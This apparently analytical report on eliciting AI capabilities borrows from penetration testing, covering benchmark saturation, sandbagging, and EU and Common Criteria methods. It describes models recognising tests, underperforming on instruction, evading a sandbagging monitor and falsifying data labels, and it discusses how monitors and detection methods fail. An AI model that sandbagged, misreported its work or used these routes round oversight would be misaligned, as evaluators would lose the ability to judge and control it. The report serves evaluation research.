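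METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the task suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of long tasks from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* already called the suite "nearly saturated". Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks. Small statistical choices had also begun to matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to the curve-fitting that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones.

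Models can improve faster than people write harder tasks to test them. In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a METR researcher says that money is not the only obstacle to making long tasks. METR and Epoch AI built MirrorCode, a suite in which models recreate existing programs from scratch, and models seem to have partly saturated it during its development.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that models have exhausted METR's suite only by the undemanding standard of 50% success, and that plenty of room remains at 80% or 95%. He has a fair point about METR's graph, because the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time is shorter than its 50% horizon and so stays within the test's range for longer. But AISI uses the 80% standard and also ran out of hard tasks. A stricter standard also doesn't help an evaluator who worries about an attacker with many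 attempts, because a success rate far below 50% may be enough for that attacker.

METR updated its tasks again in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. METR's employees considered none of them useful, so models can still improve on this test. But newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

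### When people can't supply the yardstick

Most of these tests use human performance to measure how hard a task is, and the human data are patchy. AISI has timed experts on just over a third of its narrow cyber tasks and uses estimates for the rest. METR takes the average time of the people who succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, points out that this ignores everyone who failed, and that METR had to estimate times for some tasks because nobody completed them. Accounting for failed attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47% but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

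The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for the models. A tenfold increase in human time from 3 to 30 minutes therefore added much less difficulty for them than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

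Even with better timing, evaluators would still have trouble with models that work in ways people don't. Redwood Research cites RE-Bench, a set of research tasks on which AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as people did. If evaluators trained such an agent to imitate human solutions, it might do worse than if they let it use its own methods. Evaluators could instead reward good results and let the agent search for a strategy, but some tasks have too many strategies to search. For example, a model might be unusually good at one way of hiding messages in ordinary text that no human would think to suggest.

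Human graders have a similar limit. They can spend a week judging something that a model did in five minutes, which gives them a large advantage for now. But once a model's work is good in ways they can't recognise, rewarding the model for their approval may teach it to exploit their mistakes. Researchers usually test an elicitation method by taking an ability they have already seen in a model, training the model to hide it, and checking whether the method brings it back. Redwood Research notes that this can't be done for an ability that nobody has observed.

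Evaluators can score some tasks without using human skill as the standard. They can tell whether a model has taken over a network, however strange its route. In the training competition, the score is the time that training takes. Volunteers have cut that from about 45 minutes to under two, and an agent could beat their record without anyone understanding how. Tests like these can measure superhuman performance, but they don't show how much further the model could go. Evaluators also can't use them for some of the most worrying tasks, such as planning work with a dangerous pathogen, because they can't carry out the plan and have to ask experts whether it looks right.

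### Security may not have a clear ceiling either

A security professional might find the contrast too favorable to penetration testing. A state can spend years on one target and keep its best methods secret. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian centrifuges and came to light in 2010, used four previously unknown flaws in Windows, far more than an ordinary test would use. Catalogues such as ATT&CK include only techniques that somebody has noticed, so they too give a lower bound on what attackers can do.

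AI makes the limit even harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, which suggests how suddenly attackers' abilities could grow. Zero Energy is a more direct example. AISI was among the organisations best placed to judge what an attacker could do, but GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a network that AISI had expected to withstand every model released in 2026.

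The objection is right that security has no known ceiling for attackers in general, but testers can reasonably estimate one for attackers whose past work is on record, such as the criminal gangs that rob banks. Clients often need that estimate, and evaluators have nothing comparable for people who would misuse a model. But the record is becoming less reliable, since a gang that has always relied on stolen passwords may now have a model that can find new flaws.

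The bank's testers can use such models too, and the runs on Zero Energy were cheap enough that cost would hardly stop them. But to imitate the gang properly, they would have to get at least as much out of the model as the gang does. Penetration testers then can't be sure they have elicited enough, which is the same uncertainty AI evaluators hoped to reduce by borrowing from them.

A bank can work out roughly the worst a state's hackers could do without knowing how skilled they are. They could take control of all its systems. The bank can prepare by keeping backups offline and limiting the payments any one system can approve. But the worst a model could do depends on how capable it is, which is what the evaluators are trying to find out.

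## When the model may hold back during its own test

Evaluators can measure a model's capabilities only if it performs about as well in the test as it would elsewhere. Penetration testers don't expect a bank's server to hold back, but a model might. Its low score would then be weak evidence of what it can do, however many weeks or tokens the evaluators had used.

### Four reasons for a low score

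Suppose a model answers 30% of a set of virology questions correctly, and its developer would start to worry at 50%. The score may be low because the model doesn't know the answers, it refused many of the questions, or the evaluators wrote a poor prompt. The developer may also have trained it, on purpose or by accident, to answer worse than it can. Or the model may have reasoned that a high score would lead to restrictions and deliberately given wrong answers.

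Refusals are the easiest to deal with because evaluators can usually see them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical know-how behind biological threats. GPT-6 Astra scored about 63%, below the expert mark of 80%. OpenAI then counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%, a difference of 16 questions. An evaluator who ignored the refusals would have wrongly placed the model below the expert mark. Testing a helpful-only model avoids most of the problem.

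Even refusals can be hard to spot in a finished product. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it passed flagged biology or cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a log separate from the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model they had scored.

An ordinary failure would happen to anyone using the same setup, whether or not they were running a test. The evaluators may have under-elicited the model, and methods such as METR's sorting of spurious from real failures are meant to correct that.

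A developer can deliberately train a dangerous model to underperform so that it passes a test, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. A developer may also train a model to underperform by accident. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) points out that shallow unlearning can leave a capability in place but hidden, and that training a model not to refuse may remove only its open refusals, so that it complies but does the work badly.

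Software around a model can have a similar effect. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes safeguards that Fable 5 had at launch in addition to the switches to Opus 4.8 that Anthropic told users about. These additional safeguards seem to have covered requests about developing advanced AI. Anthropic revised its description of them two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5. An evaluator who used the public version to measure the model's skill at AI research might have recorded a low score without learning why.

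Like deliberate underperformance, this kind looks the same as ordinary failure. If it happened everywhere, it would barely weaken the argument from a failed test, because misusers would get the same bad answers, at least until they trained the model further. But if it happens only during tests, the evaluators' best score *s* may be far below the score *a* that attackers could get, and more effort of the usual kind will not reveal the gap.

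### The worry in four premises

For a model that chooses to hold back, the worry runs as follows:

1. The model can recognise a test.
2. It has some reason to do badly.
3. It can do badly on the tasks that matter and normally on the rest.
4. Nobody notices.

All four must be true of the same model. If a developer trained the model to underperform, the developer's motive replaces the model's, and the model only has to react to some feature of the test.

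Evidence that models can recognise a test has grown quickly. In September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called out its evaluators or refused to answer about 13% of the time, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. A month later, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5. It explained that the model had shown clear signs of recognising all three scenarios as tests, so it did not trust the model's behaviour in them to be representative (quoted in Willison, 2025).

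The rates for current models are higher. When Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At Astra's maximum reasoning effort, the rate was 50.6%. In November, stated suspicion of being tested was more common in Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 than in any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic said this made their behaviour in real use harder to predict (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

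These rates include only what a model writes down. Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier OpenAI models did, so Transformer suggests that its true rate may be even higher. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations (the patterns of activity inside it) appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use, although this has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

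However, a model that suspects it is being tested may be wrong. In some of the 2026 incidents where models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests, the models had mistaken parts of the real world for a simulation. A model that often made this mistake and held back each time would also do bad work for paying customers, who would complain.

Most of the published rates come from tests of conduct, such as whether a model will deceive someone, which evaluators try to make realistic. They often don't do this for tests of dangerous capabilities. A multiple-choice question about virology, for example, looks like an exam question. It therefore seems safest to assume that a leading model can recognise capability tests.

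In Redwood Research's analysis, Clymer imagines a warden who asks a prisoner to try to escape, to see how clever the prisoner is. Most prisoners would see a reason not to try very hard. A model with aims of its own might likewise prefer a low score, since a high one could lead to tighter safeguards, more training or a decision not to release it.

There is little evidence that current models act on such a motive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of the model's internal use found no sandbagging. AISI looked for cases of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted and found none.

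The closest thing to a counterexample comes from one of Apollo's tests, a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra in 17 of 10,000. So a model will sometimes do bad work without being asked to, although this was not a capability test. Apollo also warns that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence in either direction, because the model often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days.

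A model may hold back without planning to deceive anyone. Anthropic suspects that when Sonnet 4.5 recognised a test, its ethical principles became more salient to it. In a test of conduct, this makes a model look better behaved than it is, but in a capability test it could make a model look less able. Clymer lists harm aversion, a leftover reluctance to do dangerous tasks, among the reasons a helpful-only model might underperform. If a model were more reluctant in an exam on pathogens than with a plausible customer, its score would be too low. This is only a possibility, but evidence against scheming is not enough to rule it out.

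Models can underperform on selected tasks when told to. OpenAI instructed Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and the accuracy of both fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so both models still showed most of their knowledge. On an internal programming benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol did not underperform even when OpenAI asked it to.

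To hide an ability completely, a model would also have to hold back very consistently. Suppose it could do a task half the time but held back in 90% of runs. Its measured success rate would be 5%, which would badly mislead anyone interested in reliability, but the probability of at least one success in 100 runs would still be 99.4%. If it held back in 99% of runs, that probability would fall to about 39%. Evaluators who repeat a task many times and treat even rare successes as evidence of the ability are therefore fairly well protected against a model that holds back only some of the time.

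OpenAI also tested whether it could detect the underperformance it had asked for. It told Astra to avoid detection and used a monitor to check the model's reasoning for signs of sandbagging. On WMDP, the monitor flagged fewer than 11% of the questions Astra got wrong under these instructions, compared with nearly all of those GPT-5.6 Sol got wrong. On the programming benchmark, it flagged none of the problems Astra got wrong. OpenAI concludes that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

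Two other findings make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. AISI estimates that Astra, without writing down any reasoning, can solve mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. It treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, which makes its finding that monitoring turned up no sandbagging slightly less convincing.

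Still, Astra evaded the monitor only when OpenAI told it to. When OpenAI merely mentioned that Astra's reasoning was monitored, the monitor detected the underperformance about as often as before. The experiment therefore shows that Astra can evade the monitor, not that it is inclined to. Motive is the least supported part of the worry about current models, but also the hardest for evaluators to check, because a model that hid its abilities would presumably hide its reasons too.

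### Why secrecy works better at a bank

Security testers face a similar problem with a bank's staff, so TIBER-EU keeps its tests secret. Recital 9 of the EU's later rules, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), explains that security staff who know of a test are likely to be more alert than usual, which alters the outcome. The firm therefore uses codenames that reveal nothing about the test and tells as few people as possible. Other staff may be told only if there are strong reasons and the officials overseeing the test agree.

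During a test, the staff do better than usual and a sandbagging model does worse, but both make the system look safer than it is. An alert guard stops an attack that would have succeeded on a normal day, while the model fails at a task it could have done for a misuser.

At the bank, secrecy works because the test is almost a real attack. The testers send the same kinds of fake emails as criminals and exploit the same flaws, on the systems the bank uses every day. A guard who spots an intruder on the network can't tell from that alone whether it's a criminal or a contractor.

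Even if nobody tells a model that it is being tested, it can usually find clues in the task. Real users seldom ask multiple-choice virology questions, and a simulated company network may have no customers, no history and one file that stands out. Evaluators can remove some of these clues, but they have to think of them first, and the model may notice others.

OpenAI has come closer than most to an unannounced test. It took 54,218 tasks from its employees' past work with coding agents and had Astra continue each one from partway through, using simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which came from a mix of models. OpenAI also showed another model pairs of real and simulated runs and asked it to pick the real one. It picked Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time, where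 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

Realism reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and it will probably help less in tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI was looking for misconduct in ordinary programming, where it had many real examples, but it has no comparable archive of employees planning work with a pathogen. Requests that resemble real misuse also tend to trigger refusals, so evaluators use helpful-only models and blunt instructions, which give the model further signs that it is being tested.

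A deeper problem is that secrecy conflicts with elicitation. A bank wants to know how its staff perform on a normal day, so penetration testers try not to disrupt it. Capability evaluators want the model's best performance, which may require special tools, worked examples, huge token limits and an instruction to keep trying. The harder they work at elicitation, the less the test resembles normal use. Evaluators seem more likely to succeed if they accept that the model may recognise the test and look for ways to get its best performance anyway, or at least to notice when they haven't.

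### Looking for signs

Clymer suggests three kinds of evidence that a model is not sandbagging: it is unable to think of sandbagging as a strategy, its score fits the trend set by earlier models, and it does better on easy problems than on hard ones, as expected.

Clymer thought models at the time could barely reason about deception in this way. That is no longer reassuring, given how Astra performs under instruction. Where an ability has a established trend, the trend is still useful. GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra both scored 84.8% on WMDP, so a successor that scored 69% would attract attention. But for new or fast-changing abilities, evaluators don't know what to expect. AISI's underestimate with Zero Energy was so large that its evaluators might not have noticed if the model had held back.

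Clymer also describes a dilemma for the model. If it holds back on a few tasks, the dip in its profile is easier to see. If it holds back on many, they will probably include tasks that engineers are working to improve, and the engineers will train the behaviour away. Clymer admits that this helps little with abilities whose normal level nobody knows.

Taylor and colleagues from AISI, the safety organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic tested how well people can spot such signs. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging. Two were password-locked, meaning the red team had trained them to sandbag unless the prompt contained a password. The researchers could use the password to prove that the ability was still there. Of these two, Cedar underperformed on many kinds of test and Oak only on hacking challenges. The other three models were honest, but the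 red team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to see whether the blue team would wrongly accuse them.

The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, whereas coin tosses would have got two or three right. It suspected all three honest models, and wrote that Cedar, one of the two sandbaggers, was the only model it would confidently deploy.

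One of the mistakes bears directly on Clymer's third sign. Yew was a small, honest model that the red team had padded to look larger. The blue team expected more from a model of its apparent size, found its failures suspicious, and put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%. Evaluators can treat an odd profile as evidence only if they know what a normal one would look like.

This test was hard because the red team deliberately tried to fool the blue team. In an earlier trial with simpler models, the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models and had no false positives. Taylor and colleagues think it likely that models without special training would reveal their sandbagging at least some of the time, but they offer no strong assurances. An evaluator who doubts a developer's honesty faces a similarly hard test, since the developer can train its model as deliberately as the red team did.

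### Training the model to do its best

If detection is unreliable, evaluators can try to remove the underperformance without first checking whether it exists. Clymer argues that fine-tuning does this. On this account, a model that sandbags follows reasoning such as "this is a test, so I should do badly". During training on correct answers, that reasoning increases the model's error, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Dropping the reasoning is an easy way to do so. It should also take few examples, because "don't sandbag" is a simple rule, like "don't refuse", which models learn quickly.

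For this to work, the model must hold back on the training tasks as well as the test tasks, or there will be nothing to correct. The training must also penalise holding back, which requires examples at least as good as the model's own best work, or graders who can recognise such work. Finally, the training must remove the behaviour. If a model holds back on only one training task in a thousand, fixing that will hardly change its average error, so the behaviour may survive.

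Clymer illustrates the first condition with ten dangerous tasks, split at random into five for training and five for testing. If the model holds back on only one task, that task has an even chance of being in the test half, where the model isn't trained on it. If it holds back on three, the chance that all three are in the test half is only 1 in 12. Training therefore works much better against broad underperformance than against the hiding of one particular skill.

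Experiments mostly support the argument, within these conditions. Password-locked models date from 2024, and early studies found that training on a few examples recovered the hidden abilities well. Hofstätter and colleagues then built a stronger lock, based on a technique called circuit-breaking, and tested several ways of recovering hidden abilities from models with either lock. On multiple-choice questions, better prompting worked on both kinds of model, but steering, which means altering a model's internal activity while it works, did not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the abilities hidden by the stronger lock. Hofstätter and colleagues found that combining methods seemed to help, and they recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators can use it.

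In the second phase of the auditing game, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. For each test, the team took a single correct answer from a stronger Claude model and repeatedly trained the model being tested on it. Cedar's scores rose sharply on the tests where it had been holding back, and the blue team identified it. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking challenges, and finished with two correct classifications out of five. When the researchers tried it afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

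Other kinds of training worked less well. Training Cedar on one kind of task improved its performance on others, including by 17 points on the hacking challenges, but training Oak on other subjects did not improve its performance on those challenges. This matches the calculation above, since Oak hid only one skill. Training the models not to refuse, which had worked in some earlier studies, raised no scores and lowered most of them.

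The one-example method was better at removing sandbagging than at proving it. An honest model gained 10 points on difficult science questions, about as much as a mildly sandbagging model might gain. Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points, less than the training did, so the training did more than recover what the lock had hidden. As with other fine-tuning, evaluators can't easily tell how much of such a gain reflects ability the model already had.

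That makes little difference to the argument from a failed test, which requires only a score close to the best that attackers could get. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on the kind of task in the test as a precaution, without waiting to detect sandbagging. If the score stays low after training on correct examples, the failure is much better evidence than it was before.

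However, the method depends on having a correct example. The blue team could get one from a stronger model, but evaluators of the world's strongest model cannot. They need a human expert to write one, and some dangerous tasks are beyond any expert or too dangerous to demonstrate. Open-ended work such as research has no single right answer to copy. Evaluators can turn to reinforcement learning, which needs no examples, but *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that models can also resist it. Taylor and colleagues add that a password lock may be easier to undo than underperformance that a model has its own reasons for. They also note that both of their sandbaggers came from the same original model.

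### Looking inside the model

Evaluators who have a model's weights can also examine its internal activity while it answers. One common tool is a probe, a simple statistical test trained to recognise a pattern in that activity, such as the one that appears when a model states something false on instruction. Bank staff can act more alert than usual during a penetration test, but they can't change what an inspector finds in the firewall settings. A good probe would give evaluators similar evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

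Probes were arguably the best method in the first phase of the auditing game. They gave high readings for deception on Cedar across many tests, and the blue team would have done better had it trusted them. But the probes also reacted to an honest model's double negatives and failed on Oak, which gave the team reason to doubt them. Evaluators also need to compare a probe's readings with readings from the same model when it is being honest, and they can't be sure when a model they distrust is being honest.

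AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reports on ten methods that the project evaluated, some of them only after the researchers knew which models were sandbagging. One method added random noise to a model's weights to try to disrupt whatever was holding it back. At the best noise level, scores rose by about 9% on average where a model was sandbagging and 4% where it wasn't, but the results overlapped too much for the method to reliably tell the two apart.

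Researchers can also interfere with a model's ability to recognize a test by changing its internal activity. When Anthropic suppressed features in Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less often. In some cases it also misbehaved more, though it remained at least as well behaved as earlier Claude models. Testers at a bank depend on secrecy, but AI evaluators don't have to remove every clue from the task if they can make the model less sensitive to clues.

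Researchers could run the same experiment on a capability test. If suppressing a model's recognition of tests raised its score on pathogen questions, that would be strong evidence that it had been holding back, because most tampering with a model makes it worse. An unchanged score would be weaker evidence that it had not been holding back, because the researchers might have suppressed the wrong features. Steering has also already failed to recover abilities that Hofstätter and colleagues knew were there.

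## Specifying the effort: attacker profiles, time limits and scoring schemes

However evaluators deal with sandbagging, they must decide how much work to do before they report a failure. Security testers record this decision in several ways. A bank and its testers agree on which attacker the test should imitate and how many days it will last. Laboratories that certify security products also score each attack for the effort it took. AI evaluators could copy these conventions, but each becomes harder to use when the target keeps changing, nobody knows the best attainable result, and the model may be sandbagging.

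### Thieves and misusers in the EU's Code of Practice

The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes an attacker profile for one purpose but not for another. Independent experts drafted the chapter, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Developers of the most advanced models can sign it as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act.

To protect a model's weights from theft, signatories set a security goal that names the attackers their defences should withstand. At a minimum, these must include outsiders who don't work for a state and are comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on one operation. These outsiders already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no access to the developer's organisation.

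In Appendix 3.2, signatories commit to eliciting capabilities with at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise under-elicitation and sandbagging, where "state of the art" is defined as going beyond best practice. Evaluators must at least match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misusers. They must also test the model with tools and scaffolds like those its users are expected to have. The appendix doesn't specify how many misusers to assume, or how much time and money they have.

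Part of this difference comes from drafting choices. Each developer writes the risk scenarios that define the relevant misusers, and has considerable freedom over how detailed those scenarios are. The drafters could have required every scenario to specify a headcount and budget. OpenAI came close to this in its worst-case test of gpt-oss, which assumed a skilled team that could spend millions of dollars on computation. Without such minimums, a developer can assume weak misusers and match them easily, although it would still have to use state-of-the-art methods.

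One attacker profile can serve for theft because all the thieves want the same thing and face the same defences. But elicitation has to cover four kinds of risk under the Code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A lone biology graduate and a criminal gang need different profiles, and a model could escape human control without anyone misusing it.

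The thieves' profile also describes a stronger attacker each year, even though the headcount and budget stay the same. Ten professionals with €1 million can now use models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, the cheaper of the two models that broke into the Zero Energy network, at a median cost of $168 a run. A requirement to use state-of-the-art methods at least becomes more demanding as methods improve.

The drafters could probably add figures for attackers' resources in cyberattacks and biological weapons, which would make it harder for developers to choose a convenient adversary. Evaluators would still have to work out how much capability an attacker with those resources could elicit from a particular model.

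### Why an equal team is not enough

In Redwood Research's analysis, Clymer judges whether a red team is adequate by comparing its labour and skills with those of the people it stands in for. By this test, the 100 contractors are adequate stand-ins for lone-wolf terrorists.

Suppose instead that the misusers had the same resources as the Code's thieves. Ten people working for three months would put in about 630 person-days. The contractors would put in 2,000 in four weeks, roughly three times as much. An evaluation team of five would put in only 100.

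Evaluators need a clear advantage over attackers, because a failure by a team that only equals them is weak evidence. If attackers had a 95% chance of success, an equally good team would still fail one time in twenty. One failed test therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only attacker success rates above 95%. Lowering that limit to 5% would require about 58 independent failures by equally good teams, by the same calculation as for failed runs.

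This applies to banks as well as models. No bank hires 58 teams, so it needs testers who are more skilled or better informed than the criminals. AI evaluators can repeat the model's part of the work cheaply, but repetition only guards against bad luck. If nobody on the team thinks of the right scaffold, every run may fail for the same reason.

Clymer's comparison covers only the people. A developer that also worries about sandbagging needs a stand-in for the model too, one that is at least as dangerous in the test as the real model could be after release. One way to make it is to fine-tune a model to stop it holding back. Without that step, 100 contractors may get the same low score as ten because the model is still underperforming on purpose.

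Counting people also misses resources that money can't easily buy. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), a guide to arguing that a model is incapable of serious cyberattacks, gives the example of a state with a private database of software vulnerabilities. The state might get better results by training a model on that database than a larger team of evaluators would with poorer examples. The guide recommends giving independent reviewers a report on the elicitation and transcripts of individual runs. Reviewers could use these to spot careless work, but they couldn't supply the missing data.

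The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises evaluators to account for any difference between their own effort or resources and an attacker's. Its draft guidelines recommend that developers write threat profiles before training a model. Each profile identifies the attackers, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, how the model could help with each task, and the harm that could result. A criminal group and a state may need separate profiles even if they would use the same capability.

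These profiles do not have to include a budget or a period of time. The institute suggests that developers record the time and resources of teams that attack a model's safeguards, but its list for capability tests covers tasks, results and methods. A developer could follow the whole list and still leave readers unable to tell how large the gap was.

Evaluators can estimate a correction for some gaps between their resources and an attacker's. In AISI's illustration, a model gained about 5.4 percentage points each time its token budget doubled. If attackers could afford eight times as many tokens as the evaluators, or three more doublings, the evaluators would add about 16 points to the model's score. They have no similar figure for how much a private database or a more inventive team would help attackers.

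For gaps like these, the institute suggests a margin of safety that is larger when a risk is more severe or less certain. Signatories of the EU Code also commit to a margin that accounts for under-elicitation and later improvements. In both cases the developer chooses the size of the margin, so whether it is adequate depends on how sound the developer's reasons are.

### What a time limit certifies

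It's easier to check how many days a team worked than whether it was more skilled than a criminal gang. Under Appendix 3.4 of the Code, evaluators should have enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The European Commission gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods.

Those four weeks include preparation. If a team spends two weeks building a test, it has only two left for elicitation and analysis. The EU's rules for financial firms, by comparison, require at least twelve weeks of active attack. Still, 20 days is more than some evaluators get; Apollo Research, for example, had three days with GPT-6 Astra.

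The European standard EN 17640, *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), covers fixed-length tests for product certification. Scheme developers who use it first assess the risks in a field, such as smart locks. They decide how strong an attacker the products should withstand, then choose the tests, the skills evaluators need and the number of days for each task.

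A certificate from such a scheme shows that competent people spent the agreed time on the agreed tests and found no attack within the chosen attacker's reach. The number of days is informative because it was chosen with that attacker in mind. The Code's 20 days are not tied to any particular misuser, so a team could work all 20 without knowing whether it had done enough.

EN 17640 divides attackers into four levels and considers fixed-time tests unlikely to work against the top two, because evaluators would probably need detailed documentation to keep up. Documentation is less useful to AI evaluators because, while a lock's maker can provide design documents, a model's developer has no document that lists everything the model can do.

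Days are also a poor measure of how much work a model has done. On Zero Energy, twelve runs of median length for GPT-6 Astra, which was slower than GPT-6.2 Astra, would take about three weeks one after another but less than two days in parallel. If evaluators cap the tokens too low, they can use all 20 days and still stop every run before the model has a chance to succeed. The Code calls for adequate computing budgets, including for long and parallel runs, but gives no amounts.

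A fixed period may also end while scores are still rising, or continue long after the team has run out of ideas. METR's stopping rule avoids this by basing the decision to stop on which failures remain. Evaluators could combine the two by working for a minimum period and then stopping only once they meet such a rule. That would at least prevent a team from stopping as soon as it had the low score it wanted.

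Extra time does little against a model that deliberately underperforms. In the auditing game, what the blue team was allowed to do mattered more than how long it had. It misjudged most of the models despite having the equivalent of 20 eight-hour person-days, and made more progress once it could train them.

Finally, a time-limited test covers only the model and methods that existed during the test. The Code addresses this through reports to the EU's AI Office. Developers must state the foreseeable conditions under which their case for release would no longer hold, and update the report if further training, new tools or more test-time compute materially changes what a model can do. They must finish a full assessment before releasing a deliberate change to a model. For their most capable models, they also commit to updating the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

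These conditions suit a hosted model fairly well. If the weights are published, the developer can still update its report when outsiders improve the model, but it can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

### Scoring an attack

Common Criteria is an international framework for certifying the security of products such as smart cards and operating systems. Its *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) lets evaluators express the effort behind an attack as a single number, the attack potential, by adding up points for five factors.

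Elapsed time scores 0 points if the attack takes a day or less and 19 if it takes more than six months. Expertise scores range from 0 for a layman to 8 for experts in several different fields. Knowledge of the target scores 0 if it is public and 11 if only a few people in the company have it. The score for window of opportunity depends on how long attackers need access to the product and how many copies they need. It is 0 for unlimited access and 10 for an attack that needs at least a month of access or at least 100 copies. Standard equipment scores 0, and several kinds of custom-built equipment score 9.

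The methodology includes an attack simple enough to score by hand. Users of a network log in at unguarded terminals with a code of four to six digits. No digit may repeat, and sequences such as 7654 are forbidden. In the worst case a user chooses only four digits, which leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 − 14 = 5,026 possibilities. A terminal locks for an hour after the sixth wrong guess, but the count resets after five minutes, so an attacker can make five guesses every five minutes without locking the terminal. On average they need 2,513 guesses, or about 42 hours.

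An attack that takes between a day and a week earns 1 point for time. This one requires no expertise, private knowledge or special equipment, and nobody limits access to the terminals, so its total is 1. Totals from 0 to 9 are rated Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and anything above that Beyond High. (The published example also arrives at 1 but describes it as below Basic, which doesn't fit the methodology's own table.)

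The rating matters because manufacturers claim resistance up to a particular level. If a manufacturer claims that a product withstands attackers with High potential and evaluators break it with an attack worth 21 points, the product fails. An attack worth 25 points would not count against it.

### Scoring an elicitation effort

Now suppose a biologist and a machine-learning engineer download an open-weight model, fine-tune it for two months on rented chips, and get it past a danger threshold on a biology test. The same table can produce a score for their work:

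| Factor | Guessing the login number | Eliciting the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | About 42 hours: 1 | Two months: 7 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Experts in two fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access: 0 | Unlimited access: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 1 (Basic) | 19 (Moderate) |

For a successful effort like this one, the total indicates roughly what the result required, and that a lone amateur probably couldn't have produced it the same way. A third month of work would have raised the total to 22, or High.

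But the score can fall quickly. If the pair publish the fine-tuned weights and someone else can run them within a day on ordinary equipment, the next person's total is 0. The same happens in security. Common Criteria acknowledges that freely distributed tools can let people with little expertise carry out advanced attacks. Both kinds of score should therefore include the date they were assigned.

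The time and expertise factors carry over with little change, provided expertise includes skill at getting good work out of models. The window of opportunity also carries over well. For a hosted model, it depends on how long an attacker can keep trying before the developer closes the account, and for published weights it is unlimited. Evaluators usually have unrestricted access to the model, so they have to score this factor for the attacker they are imitating, not for themselves.

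Knowledge of the target is harder to carry over to AI models. In security scoring, secret design information can be worth more points than any level of expertise, because it may lead an attacker straight to a flaw. A model's design documents may reveal much less, since even its developer has to test it to learn what it can do. Someone trying to misuse the model would probably gain more from knowing which prompts and training examples had worked on it before.

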